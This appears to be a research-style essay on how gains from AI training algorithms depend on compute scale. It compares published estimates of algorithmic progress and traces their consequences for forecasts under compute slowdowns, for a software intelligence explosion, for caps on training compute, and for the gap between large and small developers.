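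Forethought would be surprised if gains from reinforcement learning did not depend on scale at all, but considers the evidence inconclusive. It knows of no study that shows how these gains change with training compute, a relationship researchers can measure for pre-training. Such a study would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, each of which affects the result. Reinforcement learning may also help mainly on tasks unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

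### What reinforcement learning is worth in pre-training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain at today's scale in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering). Dividing this by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base model, gave about a ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

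The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

The factor of 10 includes the effect of longer thinking during use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can run with or without extended thinking, made it possible to roughly separate this effect from that of training. The two contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of about 3 each for a total gain of 10. The split is imperfect because even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

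The estimate also ignores improvements in pre-training, which probably makes the fitted curve too steep and the gain too low. The pairs are uncertain too, because OpenAI may have built o3, one of the reasoning models, on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that gains from reinforcement learning can't really be measured as gains in efficiency. The objection is strongest when no model without reinforcement learning could reach the new score. At lower scores, it still makes sense to convert the gain into efficiency, because a small model with reinforcement learning can match a larger one without it.

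A single estimate of a tenfold gain doesn't show whether the gain depends on scale. Suppose the score before reinforcement learning rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning then adds 10 points to a smaller model and 15 to a larger one, it is equivalent to 10 times more pre-training compute for the smaller model and 32 times more for the larger. The gain is constant only if reinforcement learning adds the same number of points at every model size. The chess and mathematics results suggest that it adds more points to larger models, but Shen and colleagues didn't convert their results into compute-equivalent gains.

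### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation can make a small model look far more efficient than the process that produced it. Suppose a teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student model trained on its outputs matches it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Most datasets record only the student's compute, which implies a 33-fold gain. If the teacher exists only to train this student, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the gain disappears. If the teacher's training compute is divided among ten such students, each has a gain of about 8-fold, before counting the compute the teacher uses to generate its outputs.

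The figure of 33 applies to a company that can already obtain the teacher's outputs, because it only has to train the student. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time must also include the teacher's compute.

Distillation also resembles an improvement that helps most in small runs. Its apparent gain shrinks as the student's training compute approaches the teacher's, because the student is unlikely to surpass its teacher. Distillation is especially likely to distort estimates based on the model that reaches a fixed capability with the least training compute. Yet Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

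Distillation can also hide a gain from reinforcement learning. As Ho and Berg point out, DeepSeek partly distilled its base model V3 from an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the later R1 would understate the gain.

### The missing compute figures

A better estimate of post-training progress would require figures for each model's pre-training and post-training compute, and for the pre-training compute of any teacher model. Laboratories publish too few of these figures for anyone to fit a trend. Anthropic has published an informal estimate that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for it. The latest items listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which run to September 2026, include no series of post-training compute by model.

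This matters because reinforcement-learning compute appears to be growing quickly, though few figures are available. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. They also report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

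Suppose a developer starts with DeepSeek's ratio, with reinforcement-learning compute at 3.75% of pre-training compute, and increases reinforcement-learning compute 100-fold while pre-training stays the same. Total training compute then grows 4.6-fold. An analyst who counts only pre-training sees no growth in compute and credits the whole improvement to software.

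## How to restate an annual rate when gains depend on scale

If gains depend on scale, a rate such as "three times a year" is incomplete because it could describe either the largest training runs or a run of constant size. To restate it, an analyst has to specify the reference algorithm, the models' compute budgets and dates, the measure of performance, and whether the rate includes gains from data and post-training.

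Restated this way, the main result of Gundlach and colleagues is that between 2012 and 2023, frontier models became 2.1 times as efficient each year relative to an LSTM, measured by loss on one web corpus and excluding gains from data or post-training, while training compute grew about 4.1 times a year to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Changing any part of this statement changes the rate. For example, Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012 because a generic LSTM of this kind was available by then. Spreading the same 3,360-fold total gain over the years since 2017, when the transformer appeared, would nearly double the rate, to 3.9 times a year.

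The annual rate depends just as much on what counts as progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small recent model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post suggests that this fall combines factors of roughly 5 from learning algorithms, 8 from data, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 6 from cheaper hardware.

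| What the analyst counts | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Algorithms and data | 40 | 1.69 |
| Algorithms, data and better use of chips | 100 | 1.93 |
| All of these and cheaper hardware | 600 | 2.49 |

The split is a guess, offered as a plausibility check. Only the first two rows are savings in FLOP.

The post also warns against counting better use of chips twice. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, and the share of peak speed it achieves falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. An analyst who counts this as a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms and also counts the new chips at full value has counted the same improvement twice. The post suggests that such double-counting explains part of Amodei's estimate of a 4-fold gain per year.

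### Apparent progress from an unchanged method

Suppose that a new method's gain over the reference algorithm grows as a power of the new method's training compute C:

G(C) = a·C^δ

If compute starts at C₀ and grows g-fold a year, it reaches C₀·g^t after t years. The gain is then

G = a·C₀^δ·(g^δ)^t

The measured gain therefore grows by a factor of g^δ a year, even though the method stays the same. With g = 4.1 and δ = 0.33, the factor is about 1.6. Gundlach and colleagues report that the gain of transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which corresponds to a δ of 0.35.

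For two power-law scaling curves with the same irreducible loss, δ is α_new/α_old − 1. The published exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 give a δ of 0.39, or apparent progress of 73% a year if the transformers' compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If the LSTM's compute grows at that rate instead, the exponent δ becomes δ/(1 + δ), or 0.28, and apparent progress falls to 48% a year. The reported 63% lies between the two. Gundlach and colleagues matched years to approximate historical model sizes, so their compute may not have grown exactly 4.1-fold every year.

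In a simple example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025, purely because developers train larger models. The post gives the rate as 50% a year, but tenfold growth over seven years is 39% a year. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 39% rate would require a δ of 0.23, which is between the values from the speech and text experiments.

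If developers also find new scale-independent improvements worth a factor of s each year, they multiply this growth, and the measured rate is s·g^δ. Dividing the measured rate by g^δ gives an estimate of s. For example, if g^δ is 1.73, a measured rate of 2.8 times a year gives an s of about 1.6.

This division is correct only if the analyst measured the gain against the old method's slope. An analyst who used a steeper slope has already attributed some of the growth to compute, and dividing by the full g^δ would remove that part twice. So 1.6 is probably too low as a restatement of Ho and colleagues' rate, because they fitted one set of exponents to both old and new architectures. The correction also doesn't apply to years before the new method existed.

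### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. Its advantage over dense transformers stays constant, because the researchers assume that using experts always halves the compute needed.

The next table shows g^δ for the exponents from earlier experiments, assuming compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Each row includes only the growth caused by larger budgets.

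| New method and reference algorithm | δ | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule against Kaplan's rule, approaching 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.46 | 1.92 |
| Modern transformer against one-layer LSTM, text | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Transformer against deeper LSTM, speech | 0.18 | 1.29 |
| Mixture of experts against dense transformer, Tian and colleagues | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Mixture of experts against dense transformer, constant gain | 0 | 1.00 |

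The zero growth against dense transformers assumes a constant gain. If Tian and colleagues are right, the same kind of model's advantage over its dense counterpart grows by about 15% a year without any new ideas. Replacing Kaplan's rule gives no steady annual rate, because the gain first shrinks and then grows as compute increases.

Comparing new methods with an old reference algorithm shows how far the field has come since that algorithm was current, but not whether this year's methods are better than last year's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could keep measuring exponential progress against LSTMs indefinitely while making no progress relative to current models.

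### Rates along the frontier and at fixed compute

A frontier rate combines the effects of better methods and growing compute budgets, while a fixed-compute rate compares old and new methods at the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about a 20-fold total gain from better methods at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years. Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

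| Path of compute | Period | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, current version | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Fixed at 10^16 FLOP, current version | 2012–2023 | about 20 | 1.3 | 31 months |
| Frontier, first version | 2017–2025 | 21,400 | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 FLOP, first version | 2017–2025 | 155 | 1.9 | 13 months |

Forethought notes that its frontier doubling time of 7 months is very close to the 8 months of Ho and colleagues. The two figures are close largely because Forethought starts counting in 2017. Epoch AI converts a similar total gain, over 20,000-fold, into an annual gain of 2.23-fold, which implies a period of about 12 years. Counted from 2012, Forethought's doubling times would be 11 and 21 months.

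#### One step in the fixed-compute rate

Even the fixed-compute rates misleadingly suggest steady progress. The 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP is the product of a roughly 60-fold gain from the switch to the transformer and a 2.6-fold gain from scale-independent improvements. Changing from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule adds almost nothing at this budget. The switch to the transformer therefore accounts for about 81% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

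Without the switch to the transformer, efficiency grew 2.6-fold over eight years, which is 13% a year, or a doubling in almost six years. The same rate applies at 10^16 FLOP, where the total gain is 20-fold and the transformer accounts for a factor of about 7.7. An annual average of 1.9 or 1.3 doesn't match the gain in the year developers adopted the transformer or in any year since.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a higher estimate for the period since 2018. It puts the gain from core algorithms, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule, at under 10 times, or about 30% a year. This combines a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, at most 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for methods they left out. These factors are informal guesses by a writer who disclaims any expertise in the subject.

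Anyone reporting a gain at fixed compute also has to specify which method's budget is fixed. With the exponents in the current version and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, the total gain is about 180-fold if the new model is trained with 10^18 FLOP and about 50-fold if the LSTM is. At 10^16 FLOP, the totals are about 31-fold and 14-fold, so the reported 20-fold gain is reasonable but not exact.

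Few developers match the frontier's budget growth exactly or keep their budget constant. A university group whose budget grows 1.5-fold a year would see apparent progress of about 17% a year (a factor of 1.5^0.39) from an unchanged transformer measured against an LSTM. The corresponding rate is 73% at the frontier and zero for a group whose budget never changes.

### The gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate

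Gundlach and colleagues compare their total gain of 3,360-fold with the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They describe the 22,000-fold gain as progress of 2.83 times a year between 2012 and 2023, but that rate compounds to about 93,000-fold over those 11 years.

Ho and colleagues calculated the factor of 22,000 for a shorter period, 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from 2014. Over nine years, that is a gain of 3.0 times a year. They seem to have used the median halving time of their ten best-fitting models, 7.8 months, instead of the 8.4 months from their preferred model. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 halvings, which take 9.4 years at 7.8 months each.

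| Estimate from Ho and colleagues | Period | Total gain | Ratio to 3,360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 6.5 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2012–2023 | 54,000 | 16 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2012–2023 | 93,000 | 28 |

For the same 11 years, the unexplained factor is therefore 16 to 28. The original 6.5 is still defensible if the LSTM represents the best available method in 2014 as well as in 2012, because the 3,360-fold gain then also applies to the shorter period, a rate of 2.5 times a year.

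Gundlach and colleagues offer rough figures from the literature for two omissions: a factor of 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Together these would reduce the gap from 6.5 to 1.4, or from 28 to 5.8. The tokenizer figure is probably too high. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it seems to come from comparing good practice with a tokenizer built from English text but used on several languages, a mistake developers of real models were unlikely to make.

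The statistical uncertainty is much larger than any of these corrections. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a total gain of anywhere from 600-fold to about 700-million-fold over 11 years. A total of 3,360-fold implies a halving time of 11.3 months, which is well inside the interval, so the two estimates are compatible even if nothing is missing. But so many other totals would also fit this interval that the agreement does little to confirm the extrapolation from small LSTMs.

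### Two models with equal compute

Comparing models trained with equal compute at different dates is a cleaner test, because the factor g^δ drops out, leaving the gain at one level of compute. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b from 2025 implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year on MMLU, or a total gain of 32 to about 3,100 times over five years. The same company trained both models, so differences in quality between laboratories can't explain the result.

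According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion. With GPT-3's training compute, gpt-oss-20b could train on up to 49 times as many tokens, or nearly 15 trillion.

This change would bring no gain in a dense model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 2.00 both for 175 billion parameters with 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 saw, and for 3.6 billion parameters with 15 trillion tokens. GPT-3 has too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on and the newer model has too few, though its small size means it takes much less compute to run. With the best split between parameters and tokens, reaching that loss would take about a third of the training compute. Comparing the two models may therefore understate what the methods of 2025 could achieve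 with GPT-3's training compute.

Post-training has the opposite effect. Unlike GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b was trained to reason before answering. Ho and Berg estimated that this kind of training improves results on science and mathematics tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If it helped as much on MMLU, the rest of the gain would be only 1.3 to 3.2 times a year.

Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. In the small experiment with recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025, the combined gain was 1.57 times a year, mostly from data. That compounds to about 10 times over five years, which would leave a factor of about 3 for everything else under the low estimate of 32.

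Distillation from a larger model could also contribute, because the student's training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate distillation from other improvements in data without knowing how the company made the training data.

The choice of test also limits the comparison. According to Epoch AI, models were already scoring close to the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had a meaningful score before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 93% on MMLU. Near the maximum, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute, and few other tests suit both an old and a new model.

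One pair of models can also be unrepresentative. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, reports a more than tenfold difference in compute between model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The families are Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia from 2023, and the comment rules out distillation and synthetic data as causes. If an unusual choice of model shifted the total gain over five years tenfold, the annual rate would change by a factor of 1.6.

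### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI sees no clean way to compare Gundlach and colleagues' result with estimates that ignore scale dependence, so the table lists the scale for each rate and what the rate includes. The range for Gundlach and colleagues' frontier rate comes from making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, so it isn't a confidence interval.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Scale | Measure | Data and post-training |
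|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed compute | 1.3 (no interval) | 10^16 FLOP | Loss on one web corpus | Neither |
| Recipes and corpora, 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65, one standard deviation) | 10^19 FLOP | Ten benchmarks | Data only |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6, sensitivity range) | Up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Loss on one web corpus | Neither |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3, 95%) | Mostly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | Data only |
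| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2 to 5 (range) | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | MMLU | Both |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2 to 50, 95%, across model families, as Epoch AI lists it) | Frontier models | Combined benchmark score | Data and some post-training |
| Scher | 20 (2 to 200, 80%) | Falling compute at fixed scores | Average of ten benchmarks | Data and some post-training |
| Anson Ho's judgement | 10 (2 to 50, 80%) | Recent models | Several kinds of evidence | Both |

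Epoch AI also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which mostly covers pre-training. It puts progress at a factor of 3 per year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

The higher rates generally come from larger models, but they also include more kinds of progress and are measured with benchmarks instead of loss, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from scale. The most comparable rows are the two from Gundlach and colleagues, which use the same measure and exclude the same things. Between them, the rate rises from 1.3 to 2.1 times a year, although both are based on the same small experiments.

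Ho's figure of 10 times a year is his overall judgement, and he says it might change from day to day. He tests it on GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. He finds it hard to believe that changes in architecture and training algorithms alone could explain a gain that large. He thinks better data and scale dependence help to explain the rest, but isn't sure they account for all of it. He is also unsure how fast software progress was before the recent growth of post-training, and thinks it may have sped up. His estimate is therefore better suited to recent models than to the whole period since GPT-2.

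## What restated rates change in forecasts and policy

Many forecasts multiply growth in training compute by a fixed rate of software progress. How much of the software rate comes from compute growth doesn't affect these forecasts while compute keeps growing at its usual pace, but it does once that pace changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reason to expect a change. Anthropic and OpenAI may expand quickly for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation.

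### When compute growth slows

Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and measured software progress is 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12.3-fold. Suppose also that half of the software progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from larger budgets. New methods then contribute a factor of 1.73 a year. The growing advantage of methods already in use contributes another 1.73, which is the rate implied by the text exponents for transformers and LSTMs. If compute growth changes to g-fold a year, effective compute grows each year by

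g · 1.73 · g^0.39

A forecaster who instead keeps the software rate at 3 gets effective compute growing by a factor of 3g per year. If compute stops growing for five years, the fixed rate gives a 243-fold rise in effective compute, while the formula gives about a 16-fold rise.

Software progress can also depend on compute because researchers need compute to run experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that experimental compute, rather than labour, limits how fast researchers find better algorithms. In their model, software growth is proportional to compute growth in the long run, so halving compute growth halves software growth. The model doesn't assume that an algorithm's gain depends on the size of the training run.

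The table shows how many years effective compute takes to rise 1,000-fold under each assumption.

| Compute growth per year | Fixed software rate | Half of software progress comes from larger runs | Software growth proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| None | 6.3 | 12.6 | Never |

All three assumptions fit the same history, and they disagree only about a slowdown.

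Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks, as timed by human experts, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. In their forecast, AI models complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

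The dates are outdated because they come from extrapolating a seven-month doubling time that has since shortened. The model is still useful for comparing a slowdown with no slowdown. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found similar slopes. That is mild evidence against large differences in slope between recent recipes, but the two families appeared within months of each other, so the comparison can't show whether slopes changed over the years.

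The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using. The group's second-quarter update for 2026 made its timelines slightly shorter. Any date derived from a threshold in effective compute depends on how software progress responds to slower compute growth, and the table shows that this response can double the wait.

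### Improving software while compute stays fixed

The fastest forecasts involve a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Compute stays roughly constant throughout, which is the extreme case of a compute slowdown.

Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research, r, defined so that doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, the threshold is r = 1. The effort needed for each successive doubling of efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 30% less time at r = 2 and twice as long at r = 0.5.

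If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts both at threefold a year, which gives r = 1. The efficiency figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and the input figure reflects growth in staff and experimental compute.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argues that estimates of r need two corrections in opposite directions. The first is to use his own estimate of software progress, 10-fold a year, which raises r. He expects r to rise several-fold, though with the same growth in inputs the formula gives about a doubling, to 2.1. The second correction lowers r, because part of the measured progress came from larger training runs and the usual models attribute it to research.

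The size of the second correction is unknown. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, which the article concludes "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses r to derive a test that companies could apply. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on this index, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. If better algorithms help as much as more compute, progress sustains its own acceleration when each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/(6.5·r). The paper calculates this threshold only for r = 1. The other rows below apply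 Ho's corrections.

| Measured software progress per year | Share due to larger training runs | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3 times | Half | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10 times | None | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | Half | 1.05 | 15% |

To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point over those 16 points. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Only the third row, which uses Ho's faster rate and ignores scale dependence, puts the threshold below 9%. A reader who accepts those assumptions would conclude that self-sustaining acceleration may have begun. Applying both corrections gives almost the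 same threshold as applying neither.

These figures could change for several reasons. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimate of r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The productivity gain per point is probably rising as models improve, which has the opposite effect. The slope of 6.5 also comes from comparing models with different amounts of compute. If gains depend on scale, better algorithms at constant compute may add fewer points than this slope implies, and the threshold would be higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who produced the estimates call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

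Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the question. He still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

### Why scale dependence could raise the odds

In Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, James Tillman points out that the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If most past gains depended on larger runs, past progress at constant compute was slower, and a simple extrapolation predicts slow progress in the future. But the evidence also makes that extrapolation less reliable. Tillman pictures a separate pool of possible improvements for each range of compute, which researchers can explore only once they can afford runs of that size. A feedback loop that starts when training runs reach 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that nobody could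 have found at 10^27 FLOP.

Larger runs may also make discoveries easier. A new method has to outperform an older one that researchers have spent years tuning. A rough first version may fall short if the new method's true advantage is 1.2-fold, but even a bad implementation will do better if the advantage is 100-fold. More compute can therefore partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

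This argument raises the odds of an explosion only if the new pools are richer than the old ones. Tillman offers only analogies for this. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't, and there is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. Even a rich pool might produce only a burst of progress, because compute stays constant during the loop and no further pools open up. The argument therefore supports wide uncertainty more than it supports expecting an explosion. It applies more to a loop that starts after much more scaling than to one that starts now.

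Automated researchers might also avoid the need for larger runs. Ho suggests that they could find many scale-independent improvements, or methods that scale well enough to help a great deal at today's compute budgets. He suspects both are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that human researchers may not have looked, because companies that expect ever larger budgets have little incentive to search for methods that make the most of a fixed one. If compute stayed limited for a long time, researchers might turn to small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past progress at fixed compute would then understate what a determined effort could achieve.

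AI systems could also work mainly on data, for example by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. This would weaken the compute bottleneck if gains from data don't depend on scale. But Forethought expects data to get harder to improve during such a loop, because current methods draw on existing human work. Once the data is as good as the best of that work, AI systems have to create something better themselves, which takes time and compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not prevent acceleration, because the extra difficulty is about the same at every later step. It would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of the explosion.

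#### Recent gains and training compute

In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had risen over the previous year with little growth in training compute. If that is right, it would be the strongest evidence that software can advance without larger training runs. Later evidence supports the claim that capabilities rose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

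The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up.

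The claim about compute is harder to check. A September 2025 newsletter listed by Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. That supports Ho for one important release. But the same newsletter predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the pattern, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes compute data for models since 2024 as scarce. It is therefore impossible to tell from public figures whether the gains of 2026 came with little extra compute.

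Even if pre-training compute stayed flat, developers were using more compute for reinforcement learning and to let models think longer. The record up to early 2026 shows that progress doesn't require ever larger pre-training runs, but we can't infer from it how fast software would improve if all compute stopped growing.

### Legal caps on training runs

A cap on training compute weakens as software improves, because developers can do more with the permitted amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal discussed in Forethought's notes, recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It states that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Partly for this reason, it would restrict research on algorithms, though it acknowledges such a ban is controversial and would normally be a bad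 idea.

The rate of software progress determines how long the cap stays effective. If the largest runs before the cap use 10^26 FLOP, software has to improve 100-fold before a run at the cap can match them.

| Annual fall in the compute needed | Source of the rate | Years until a capped run catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The proposed agreement | 4.2 |
| 1.73 times | Half of threefold progress, on a logarithmic scale | 8.4 |
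| 1.57 times | Recipes and corpora tested up to 10^19 FLOP | 10 |
| 1.3 times | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 18 |

Tillman concludes that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap would be more effective than its designers assumed, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Tillman is right about the direction of both effects, but the longest delays in the table are too optimistic for a regulator to rely on. Gundlach and colleagues' rate leaves out improvements in data and post-training, which would make a cap less effective, and many scale-dependent methods already work well at 10^24 FLOP.

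A cap would also give every laboratory a reason to look for methods that help below the limit, because larger runs would be illegal. Progress there could then exceed the historical rate. Developers could also train capped models on the outputs of stronger models that already exist, so a cap would be better at preventing new capabilities than at keeping existing ones out of smaller models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that a threshold is difficult to choose because some improvements help at any scale and some methods use more compute after training.

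The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would increase the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035 while reducing the rate of algorithmic progress. Scale dependence makes the slowdown in research harder to enforce, because larger runs make new methods easier to find. If an undiscovered method's gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the gain grows 64-fold over that range, and a much cruder version of the method would be enough to reveal its value.

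### Large and small developers

When algorithmic gains grow with scale, a published idea is worth more to a developer with more compute. Suppose one developer has 100 times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the gain from switching grows 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap in their effective compute widens from 100-fold to nearly 600-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers' gains from algorithms have been closer in size to those from better hardware, while frontier developers have benefited far more.

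The large developer may also find ideas sooner. Josephson argues that companies with plenty of compute can run medium-sized experiments that reveal which methods work at scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that progress hasn't slowed, even though fewer frontier training runs are possible as each one grows. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers have. If Josephson is right, chip export restrictions slow both the discovery and the use of new methods, though improvements that work at any scale would continue.

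These arguments seem to conflict with how quickly some open models have caught up. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. The final training run of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

However, DeepSeek is a poor example of a small developer. Josephson attributes its efficiency to a mixture-of-experts design, a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and says the most important of these innovations work best at scale. DeepSeek had enough compute to benefit from them. Llama 3.1-405B, which Rohin Shah considers inefficient, is also an easy model to beat.

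A developer can also keep matching the leader's earlier results without closing the gap with the leader. In this section's opening example, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 1.8 years behind if gains didn't depend on scale, and 2.5 years behind if they grew with scale as they do for transformers over LSTMs. In both cases, it would reach the leader's old results with far less compute than the leader had used, but its lag would stay constant over time.

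So if a follower lags by only a few months, it has more compute than this, has better methods or data, or can learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI considers fast software progress a large part of the explanation for DeepSeek's catch-up, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, but also cites an argument that distillation doesn't explain all of the catch-up by Chinese models. Fast catch-up would be evidence against scale dependence only if the developer had much less compute and hadn't trained on a stronger model's outputs.
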